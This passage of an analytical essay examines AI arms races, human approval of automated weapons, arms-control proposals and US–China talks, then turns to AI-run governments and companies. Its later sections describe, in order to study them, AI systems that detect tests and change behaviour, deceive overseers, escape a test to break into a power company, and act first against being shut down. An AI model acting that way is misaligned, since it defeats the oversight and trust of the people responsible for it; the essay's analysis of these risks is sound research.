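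A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The other teams get 1 − *E* from that success, where *E* measures the enmity between teams, so at *E* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning is worth *sE* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, in which case the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*nE*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *E* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

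The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger *μ*, which means ability matters more relative to cutting corners. Fewer teams usually lower the risk too, except when each team knows only its own ability and *μ* is high. At *μ* = 10 and *E* = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

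Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' ability. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, so more openness does not always make a race safer. But the information in the model is only about ability. In a stag hunt, a nervous government needs to know that its rival has kept human approval.

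Armstrong and colleagues assume that caution always reduces speed and that no team can stay out of the race. They also leave out agreements between teams, though they suggest that friendlier teams might reach them. So their model shows how a race can reduce caution once everyone is in it, but it can't show that a country has to enter.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the United States and China may still be able to avoid such a race. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should work on safety, alone and with others, instead of provoking China. They also count losing control of the AI as a danger of racing, which makes *a* very large. Someone who thinks the winner would keep control and dominate the world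 will put *g* much higher, and will see a prisoner's dilemma instead of a chance for restraint.

### Later rounds and doubts about the rival

The four-case game is played only once, but rivals usually face each other for years. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats every year, and both countries keep approval until one removes it, after which neither trusts the other again. The country that removes approval first gains 8 that year and loses 5 in every later year, so it does better to keep approval if it expects the contest to last at least two more years.

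A country can punish a rival for removing human approval only if it can detect the removal and doesn't lose the war on the first day. Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that cheating on any one of them gains little and the other side can stop cooperating in time. Two countries might begin by requiring human approval for one type of drone in one area, although they would still need some way to check compliance.

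Arms also accumulate from year to year. Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that the standard models leave out this build-up, the choice of whether to arm, or the option of using the weapons. In one possible outcome of his own model, two equal states keep building until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a sudden burst of arming. The competition then stops, though both states have more weapons than they would like.

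Uncertainty about the rival matters most in the stag hunt. If the rival has automated, matching it saves 5 points, and if it hasn't, removing approval loses 1 point. Removing approval is therefore better if the chance that the rival has automated is above one in six. An intelligence service that overestimated that chance, as American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, could lead its government to remove approval and push a rival that had kept approval to automate in response.

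Fear can also spread between governments that would prefer restraint. Suppose one government in ten will automate regardless of what its rival does. Another one in ten is nervous enough to automate if there is a 10 percent risk that its rival will. The other eight tolerate a risk of up to 17 percent, the limit in the stag hunt, and no government knows which type its rival is. The first group creates a 10 percent risk, so the nervous governments automate. That raises the risk to 20 percent, so the other eight automate too. Schelling's first model had no chain reaction like this because his two players had the same payoffs and knew each other's chances of attacking.

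Doubt has a different effect in Chicken, where a country that removes approval gains 8 if its rival is slow and loses 1 if its rival is fast. It should therefore remove approval unless it is at least 89 percent sure that the rival already has. Better intelligence would help prevent the worst outcome, in which both countries automate because neither knew what the other had done.

### Becoming harder to hurt

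A country can also change the game by reducing *l*. Suppose an air base parks 40 aircraft in rows, and a drone swarm arriving with two minutes' warning could destroy 30 of them. The commander has a strong case for guns that fire without human approval. If the aircraft stand in concrete shelters spread over several bases, the same swarm might destroy five. The commander can then accept the delay of having an officer check whether the approaching objects are drones or friendly helicopters.

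In the stag hunt, one country can remove the danger for both without any agreement. Suppose it spends enough on shelters to cut its own *l* from 10 to 4. It then does better by keeping approval, whatever its rival does. The rival can work this out, and it keeps approval too because it would score −1 by automating alone. If both would otherwise have automated and scored −5, the shelters are worth building at any cost below 5.

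The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape. A country that cut its *l* to 4 would stay slow and lose 4 instead of 5, but its rival would still automate and score 8. But an attacker often gains by destroying things, so shelters usually reduce the rival's *g* too. If both countries sheltered their aircraft and this cut *g* to 1 and *l* to 4, neither would have a reason to remove approval.

Schelling made this case for nuclear forces. Early-warning systems and missiles that can survive an attack both deter an enemy, but they compete for the same money. Survivable missiles, such as those on submarines, let a government wait out a doubtful warning, and an enemy that knows this can wait as well. Both sides could then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait," according to the passages that Isegoria reprints.

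Jervis explains that this matters beyond nuclear weapons because a state that can survive being exploited can respond after its rival has moved, instead of guessing what the rival will do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders, so if it waited until it was sure of a threat, it might have been too late.

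He also argued that states can protect themselves without frightening each other when defending is easier than attacking and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles close to its own ship does little to threaten anyone else's coast, so a rival has little reason to answer it with autonomous strike drones. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree that a strong advantage for defence is best for states. But in their model states do worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, contrary to the common view that they always become worse off as attacking gets easier.

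Becoming harder to hurt has limits. A country can't put its cities or aircraft carriers in concrete shelters, and a rival may respond to better protection by building more drones. A powerful country that no longer fears retaliation may also start to bully others, as Jervis warned. Some protective steps also look like preparations for war. Schelling's example was moving civilians into fallout shelters during a crisis, which could convince an enemy that an attack was coming.

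A similar problem arises if a country keeps human approval but prepares its weapons to work without it, so that it can switch over within an hour if its rival does. This makes waiting less risky, which may appeal to a country that only partly trusts its rival. But the rival then faces weapons that could act alone after a single order, and may decide to remove human approval from its own weapons first. The rival would have much less to fear if the country built concrete shelters for its aircraft instead.

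## Agreements to limit the speed of automated decisions

A *tempo restraint* is a rule or agreement that limits how fast automated systems may act, or how far they may act without people. Unlike building shelters, which a country can do alone, it requires the rival's consent. The argument's fifth premise is that rivals can't reach such an agreement. No authority can impose a slower pace on China, Russia and the United States the way a stock exchange could impose batch auctions on every trader.

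Limits on decision speed, such as a rule that an officer must approve each shot, are separate from the calls in 2026 to slow the development of AI. Such a rule wouldn't delay the building of stronger models, and existing guns could still fire automatically during a pause in development.

According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agreements are more likely to succeed when a weapon's military value is low compared with the horror it causes and when few countries have to join. It also helps if countries can state the limit clearly, keep to it and check that others do. Even a partly successful agreement can be useful. Proposals to limit the speed of automated decisions differ most in how much of a country's compliance a rival could check.

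| What the agreement limits | Example | What a rival could observe | How quickly a country could break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which decisions need a person | Only a person may order a nuclear launch | Almost nothing before the launch | Seconds, in secret |
| Where and when automatic modes may be on | No armed autonomous drones near a border | Drones in the zone, but not their settings | As long as the drones take to get there |
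| How systems behave near each other | No targeting radar pointed at the other side's ships | The behaviour itself | Seconds, but openly |
| How rivals talk during an incident | A warning when an AI system goes wrong | Whether anyone calls or answers | At once, by staying silent |

### Which decisions need a person

Governments have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have issued similar statements, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which urged Washington and Beijing to decide how to implement and verify the pledge.

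A country with well-hidden submarines gives up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because it can retaliate hours after an attack. A weaker country may be less willing to make that promise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to human control, since automatic launch might appeal to states that are falling behind their rivals, and the Soviet Dead Hand system is a precedent.

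The pledge also covers only the final decision to launch. A president could keep the pledge and still order a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a summary of such pledges last reviewed in July 2026, describes widespread concern that AI in nuclear operations will raise the risk of miscalculation by weakening human control. The association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". Stanislav Petrov could reject a false warning in 1983 partly because he could compare it with ground radar. The 2024 statement does not mention this kind of check, but a promise to keep a second, independent source of warning would protect it.

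In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have reached an agreement that goes beyond nuclear weapons. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said the agreement covered "major" military actions and operations. Under the first description an officer would have to approve each shot, while under the second a president could order a campaign like the one against Iran and let software choose all 13,000 targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

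Two researchers had proposed more exact limits in September. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) pairs an American view, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, with a Chinese one, by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises both. Under Sisson's proposal, only people could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that a malfunctioning or hijacked system might launch such an attack, and that the victim couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

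Both proposals restrict attacks that a country would rarely need to launch within seconds. Taking an hour to authorise an attack on a power grid would probably do little harm, whereas a ship's captain who took an hour to respond to an incoming missile would lose the ship. But software that defends a network might strike back at the computers attacking it, and the two governments would have to decide whether that counts as starting an attack.

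Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. Suppose both promise meaningful control of air strikes, but one requires an officer to spend ten minutes checking the intelligence on each target, while the other only requires an officer to press a button within ninety seconds. Each could accuse the other of cheating, or learn nothing from its promise.

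Agreeing on a definition has been slow. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together for unofficial talks. The talks led to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), but the experts wrote parallel American and Chinese glossaries to find out what the other side meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had no agreed version and that the Americans didn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". American policy on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives commanders more discretion.

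### What larger groups of countries have agreed

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. It calls for governments to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It isn't binding and doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a country could endorse it and still give its weapons as much autonomy as a rival does.

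Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But China's delegation presented its own idea of "human-centered" military AI there.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement midway through the November 2026 review conference in Geneva (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

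Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that majority lost. Early in the week most delegations supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning they were offering to negotiate an instrument and decide later whether it would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that an expert group will continue work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether to make it binding.

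This is good evidence for the fifth premise if the agreement has to be a treaty that includes all the main military powers. The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But Russia, China and the United States, whose rivalry motivates the argument, stayed out of both treaties.

The landmine treaty has since shown that restraint can fail when a rival isn't bound by it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which isn't a party. Their reasoning was much like the argument for matching a rival's speed. The treaty required six months' notice, so their plans were public long before they were free to lay mines. By contrast, a government can drop human approval overnight without telling anyone.

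### Where and when automatic modes may be on

Two rivals could agree to keep their autonomous weapons far enough from each other that people have time to decide. The minimum distance is the weapon's speed multiplied by the time a person needs. If an officer needs five minutes, a drone flying at 200 km an hour has to start at least 17 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second has to start 90 km away, and a hypersonic one flying at 1,500 metres a second, 450 km away.

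Such a buffer is practical for slow drones on a land border, but often not for missiles. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a defender there would have about seven minutes against the slower missile and less than 90 seconds against the hypersonic one.

After their war in 1973, Egypt and Israel agreed to restrict the troops and tanks that each could keep near a buffer zone in the Sinai, and from 1976 American civilians ran sensors that watched the mountain passes. Neither side had to know the other's orders, because tanks take hours to cross a desert and the sensors would detect them. Small drones are harder to watch than tanks, since a soldier can hide several in a van, so a ban on large armed drones within 50 km of a border would be easier to check than a ban on every drone that can choose a target.

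Limiting when automatic fire is allowed would require less sacrifice but be harder to check. The two countries could promise to leave automatic fire off except during an attack. They would give up almost nothing in peacetime, because by the break-even rule, the crew of a ship that faces one false alarm a week and one real attack every ten years should ask for human approval anyway. But a rival can't tell which mode a gun is in when it isn't firing, and the crew can change the mode in seconds.

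### How systems behave near each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, pointed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer USS Walker scraped against two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks, for instance by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also required each government to give a few days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping, and the two navies to meet every year to review complaints.

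The agreement removed some of the situations in which a captain had to decide within seconds whether to fire, because a ship not pointing its guns at anyone is much less likely to look as if it is about to shoot. It didn't limit how quickly a captain could fire.

The agreement's record is good, despite some breaches. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said the number of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may account for part of the fall, and it is impossible to know how many incidents there would have been without the agreement. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were much worse. In 1984 the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares at an American frigate, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the American ships had a right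 to be there. In 2016 Russian jets flew very low past an American destroyer in the Baltic, but neither this nor the two earlier incidents led to shooting.

The agreement has lasted without inspectors, probably because a captain knows at once when another ship breaks the rules, and because harassing a ship gains little and invites the same treatment in return. In terms of the four-case game, the gain from cheating is small, so reassurance can work.

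In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz has since described it as a forum in which countries would share information about where they are deploying military systems that use machine learning, to keep accidents from escalating. It could build on existing talks between the US and China about incidents at sea.

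In the earlier example, a coastal battery points its radar at any aircraft within 50 km, and the neighbouring country's drones fire at any radar that locks onto them. If the two governments discussed these rules in advance, they could find the problem without exchanging any code. The drones' owner might promise that they would leave when a radar locked onto them, and fire only if someone launched a missile. If the battery's owner then saw the drones leave in fifty encounters, it would have some evidence about the software, although the drones' owner could still change it at any time.

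Machines would need more exact rules than sailors did. The Soviet side wanted minimum distances in the 1972 agreement, but the Americans refused, so a ship watching another only has to stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. A captain can judge what that means in fog or a storm, but for most weapon software, an engineer would have to turn it into numbers. An enemy that learned the numbers could keep a drone one metre outside the limit all day. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that a person can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that the AI of the time could not. Today's language models handle vague instructions much better, but the small drones in Ukraine don't run on them.

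*Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes the organization's $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Few people had worked on the idea at the time. At a workshop in the project, one person guessed that the participants had spent more hours that day on such measures for autonomous systems than everyone combined had previously spent on them.

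CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) offers an encouraging precedent: even adversaries have agreed on rules for encounters during tense periods of military change. A War on the Rocks article on rules for drones is less optimistic, citing exercises that suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. That seems plausible, since a navy that expects war within days may want to provoke its rival's machines to find out how they respond.

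### How rivals talk during an incident

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments made more progress on talking to each other than on agreeing to any limit. Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). When Xi visited the White House in September, they agreed to hold the next exchange by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is called "super intelligence" because the Trump administration uses that term for all AI. Lonergan adds that the two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and that the Chinese summary of the meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control".

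Lonergan treats the talks and the channel as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. She doesn't call them arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and wouldn't restrain either country's AI.

Suppose an American AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might suspect the first stage of an attack, but a call within the hour to say that it was an accident could keep them from retaliating. Jiang's proposed military hotline is for cases like this, including ones in which the caller can only say that an investigation has begun. An attacker could lie about an accident, but the lie would be harder to keep up if the attacker had also promised to shut the agent down and the intrusion continued.

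In mid-November the thresholds for sending an alert were unclear, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The record of the existing military hotline isn't promising. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident in February 2023. She expects nobody in the Chinese system to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The two militaries still meet, however. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

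A hotline is too slow to stop two systems that exchange fire within seconds, even if someone answers immediately. It can help only if there is a lull afterwards, for instance because both sides' drones have run out of ammunition. Governments could make a lull more likely by programming their weapons to stop after a few shots until a person tells them to continue. This is much like the five-second pause in Chicago, except that each country would have to trust the other to have programmed its weapons to pause.

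### The switch that nobody can see

The most serious objection to limiting the speed of automated decisions is that a country can switch a weapon from supervised to automatic mode by changing its software or its orders, which need not alter its appearance. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". An inspector who examined every drone on a base would know little about their settings the next day.

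Countries benefit from cheating when it is hard to detect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a country that dropped human approval gained 8 a year until its rival responded, then lost 5 a year. If the rival took three years to notice, the cheater would gain 24, and five years of losses would then cancel that out. Few governments plan that far ahead, so in a true prisoner's dilemma a promise to keep a person in the loop is probably worth little without some way to check it.

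A weapon's hardware and behaviour give partial clues about whether a person controls it. Investigators knew that nobody was controlling the later V2U drones because the drones had no modem. Two countries could therefore agree that every armed drone must carry a working data link, and a single wreck without one would expose a violation. Similarly, if a battery regularly fires half a second after a target appears, no officer is approving its shots. But these clues can only prove that a person is missing. A drone with a modem may still choose its own targets, and a program can be set to wait thirty seconds before firing so that an officer appears to be deciding.

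Limits on visible equipment make hidden changes to its settings matter less. If a country has 50 armed drones near a border instead of 5,000, switching them all to automatic overnight gives it much less of an advantage. Satellites could check compliance for at least the larger launchers and airfields. But a rival would have to agree to give up drones, and an army that relies on thousands of cheap ones probably won't.

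Logs could help after an incident. Each weapon would record when it found a target, who approved the shot and when it fired. So that later changes could be detected, the government could publish a *hash* every day, a short code calculated from the log that would almost certainly change if anyone altered an entry. After a disputed shot, the government would hand over that day's log, and the rival could check that it produced the same code. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since the hash was published, but not that the entries were true when they were recorded. A government could cheat by programming the weapon to record an approval that no officer gave. Handing over a full log would also reveal how the weapon finds its targets.

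Governments may still want accurate logs for their own use. The data that the Vincennes recorded in 1988 let the US Navy correct its initial public claim that the airliner was diving. A rival is more likely to believe a log of an accident that embarrasses the country releasing it, since few governments would forge evidence of their own mistake.

Some of these checks are less necessary because both sides want to avoid accidents. A government that expects its own machines to shoot down airliners has a reason to keep an officer in charge whatever its rival does. It loses that reason if it thinks the machines are accurate, or if the victims would mostly be foreigners it doesn't care about. Mutual interest is therefore a good basis for rules about peacetime patrols, where both navies would suffer from an accidental war, but a poor one for rules about a war already under way.

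Unilateral restraint needs no verification. A navy can leave its guns out of automatic mode in peacetime, and an air force can require an officer to compare a target building with a recent photograph before every strike. Neither practice gives a rival much to exploit. If the rival copies it, both countries are safer, and if it doesn't, the careful country has still avoided some false engagements.

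Countries keep to this kind of restraint only while they give up little by doing so. Horowitz and Scharre found that restraints on new weapons often collapsed in war, even when both sides had wanted them. The crew of a ship attacked with missiles three times a week will turn on automatic fire whatever their government has signed. An agreement that forbade this would probably fail. A frightened captain would find it much easier to follow one that allowed automatic defence against missiles but required a person to approve attacks on cities, ships and power grids.

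## Extending the argument to governments and companies run by advanced AI

A captain who follows such an agreement still takes orders from a government run by people. But according to the broadest version of the argument, once AI plans and decides better and faster than people, any government or company that keeps people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Authority would then pass to machines, though nobody wanted it to.

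Researchers call this *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust it. In *active* loss of control, AI systems evade or resist human oversight. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 noted that competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more to AI than they otherwise would.

### How competition could move decisions to machines

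Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until they can mine, build and transport everything they need without outside help. Their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people, but goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

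Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because whoever automates next keeps gaining a competitive advantage. He compares this to a group of people who keep walking to a restaurant even if one wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Making one company behave well might therefore achieve little, while easing the competitive pressure on all of them could change the outcome.

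In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes how oversight could disappear inside a company. In his scenario, employees check the AI's work carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

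Hendrycks also expects competition to favour AI that deceives people and seeks power, over many generations, even if nobody designs it to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies don't want an AI that deceives *them*, so they will also select for honesty, but the danger is that they can do this only where they are able to check whether the AI is honest.

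Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, much as some governments funded by oil can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight would face "a significant competitive disadvantage", and that countries relying on people for defence or regulation might face one too. Voters could try to pass laws protecting their role, but automated companies could spend their growing profits lobbying against those laws.

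Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every change reinforces the last, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why people might fail to stop the process, but Jedlička is right that they give resistance a small role. He doesn't expect a calm outcome either, because the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict.

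He also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The belief that companies run by people are bound to lose could come true in the same way, if it led investors to move their money elsewhere.

### "Beyond Belief"

In "Beyond Belief", the last essay of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) accept that armed forces must remove human approval. They argue that the United States must lead in "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently, and they think AI can escape the biological limits on human intelligence. On the danger of waiting for approval, they quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

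They also expect China and Russia to have strong motives for building such systems. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and fear an American lead, and their rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. This last motive is weaker than it looks, because replacing soldiers lowers the risk of a coup only if the machines are more obedient, and a ruler who doubts that they are has a reason to keep the soldiers.

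Hill and Gerras want AI to prove itself against the best human experts in complex simulated battles before it is given command. They expect that arms control won't stop these systems, but think it could still prevent a destabilizing arms race and the spread of versions without safety controls. In their view, the United States needs such weapons itself to have any influence over the rules.

The proposed tests would be a good way to find out whether AI can win battles, but would reveal much less about what an AI would do with an army after winning. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

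### When the delegate becomes the opponent

An AI that managed a government's army, budget and research might have aims of its own, such as taking control of the country, and the government would have given it the means to pursue them. An automatic gun can shoot down the wrong aircraft, but it doesn't pose this risk.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race to superintelligence. A country's rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third means that neither country might win, since the AI that one of them built to beat the other could end up dominating both. The four-case game leaves this out because it has only two players.

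The AI could harm people without being hostile, by using resources they need. A new security dilemma could also arise, in which people want to shut the AI down before it becomes too powerful, and the AI, expecting this, has a reason to act first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that an American government might not use its lead for safety. A lead gives a careful government more time than a close race would, but a government that has spent years warning that any delay means defeat may find it hard to slow down once it is ahead.

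Authority over a government or an economy may also be hard to take back, whereas an army can put an officer back in charge of a gun by changing its orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which regaining control of AI is extremely costly or impossible, though it adds that experts disagree greatly about how likely they are. Even an obedient AI could be difficult to replace if a company had long ago dismissed everyone who knew how to do the AI's job. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who program "red lines" into fleets of drones to appear tough. When fighting breaks out, the leaders want to loosen the rules, but doing so makes them look weak to their own voters.

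If a decision can't be undone, it can be worth waiting to learn more. Suppose that letting AI run a country's economy would gain 10 a year but has a 5 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. If a year of testing would reduce that chance to 3 percent, waiting gives up 10 but reduces the expected loss by 20. If waiting also creates a 2 percent chance that a rival gains a permanent advantage, and that would be just as bad, it adds 20 back to the expected loss and is no longer worthwhile. The decision to wait therefore depends heavily on whether a rival could gain a permanent advantage within a year.

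### Decisions that take years

Suppose a company takes two years to build a factory, and its board spends a week reviewing the plan. Removing the review would save about 1 percent of the time, so speed is a poor reason to remove human approval from decisions like this.

The number of decisions is a better reason than speed for removing human approval. An AI might set thousands of prices and order from hundreds of suppliers every day, and no board could review them all. But a board can let AI set prices and still decide whether to enter a new market. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that AI systems act like professional advisers, who must obtain informed consent for important decisions. Small decisions still add up, though, and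 after a few years of automatic hiring and purchasing, a company might have changed direction without its board ever approving the change.

People may also reject good plans because they don't understand them. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether an officer would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that seemed, by all their training, certain to fail. They cite the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War, when General Ulysses Grant marched inland away from his supply lines, against General William Sherman's advice, and captured the city. If an AI proposed something that looked equally reckless, a committee would probably refuse, however much time it had.

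Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. A board that can't tell them apart rejects 20 at random, which on average blocks 18 good plans and 2 bad ones. If a bad plan does five times as much harm as a good plan does good, the board would do better to accept everything. If it does fifty times as much, the board should stop using the AI. In either case, the board's approval is useful only if it can recognise at least some of the bad plans, perhaps with help from a different AI.

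### Keeping the goals and delegating the decisions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to think people could delegate to AI without losing out. Suppose an AI with its own aims controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people have AI that is just as capable and does what they want, they can use each 1 percent of their resources the way the other AI uses its share. They should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future.

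This depends on Christiano's assumption, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that for any strategy an untrustworthy AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The influence has to be flexible, like money that its owner can later spend on anything. An owner could tell the AI to make money and "make sure that I remain in control of that company", without having to approve each of its decisions. Christiano therefore gives up human approval of individual actions, as advocates of autonomy want, but rejects the conclusion that people must also give up their goals.

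The assumption has several known exceptions. It fails if trustworthy AI is much less capable than untrustworthy AI, for example because its makers had to restrict it to make it safe. It can fail if AI systems cooperate with each other better than people do. An AI might also care more about the distant future than most people, and so invest more and spend less, though Christiano thinks this would give it only a one-time advantage. He also worries that some people will hand their resources to an AI that doesn't share their aims, because they think at the time that it's a good idea. People also need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither could make threats against them that they couldn't make in return.

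Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised a more basic objection in reply to Christiano. He argued that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, so it will do worse than one that pursues a long-term goal directly. Christiano answered that he meant deferring to the wishes users would have after reflection, including the wish to stay in control. This makes the AI more competitive, but it must then work out what those wishes are, and its users may find it hard to check whether it got them right.

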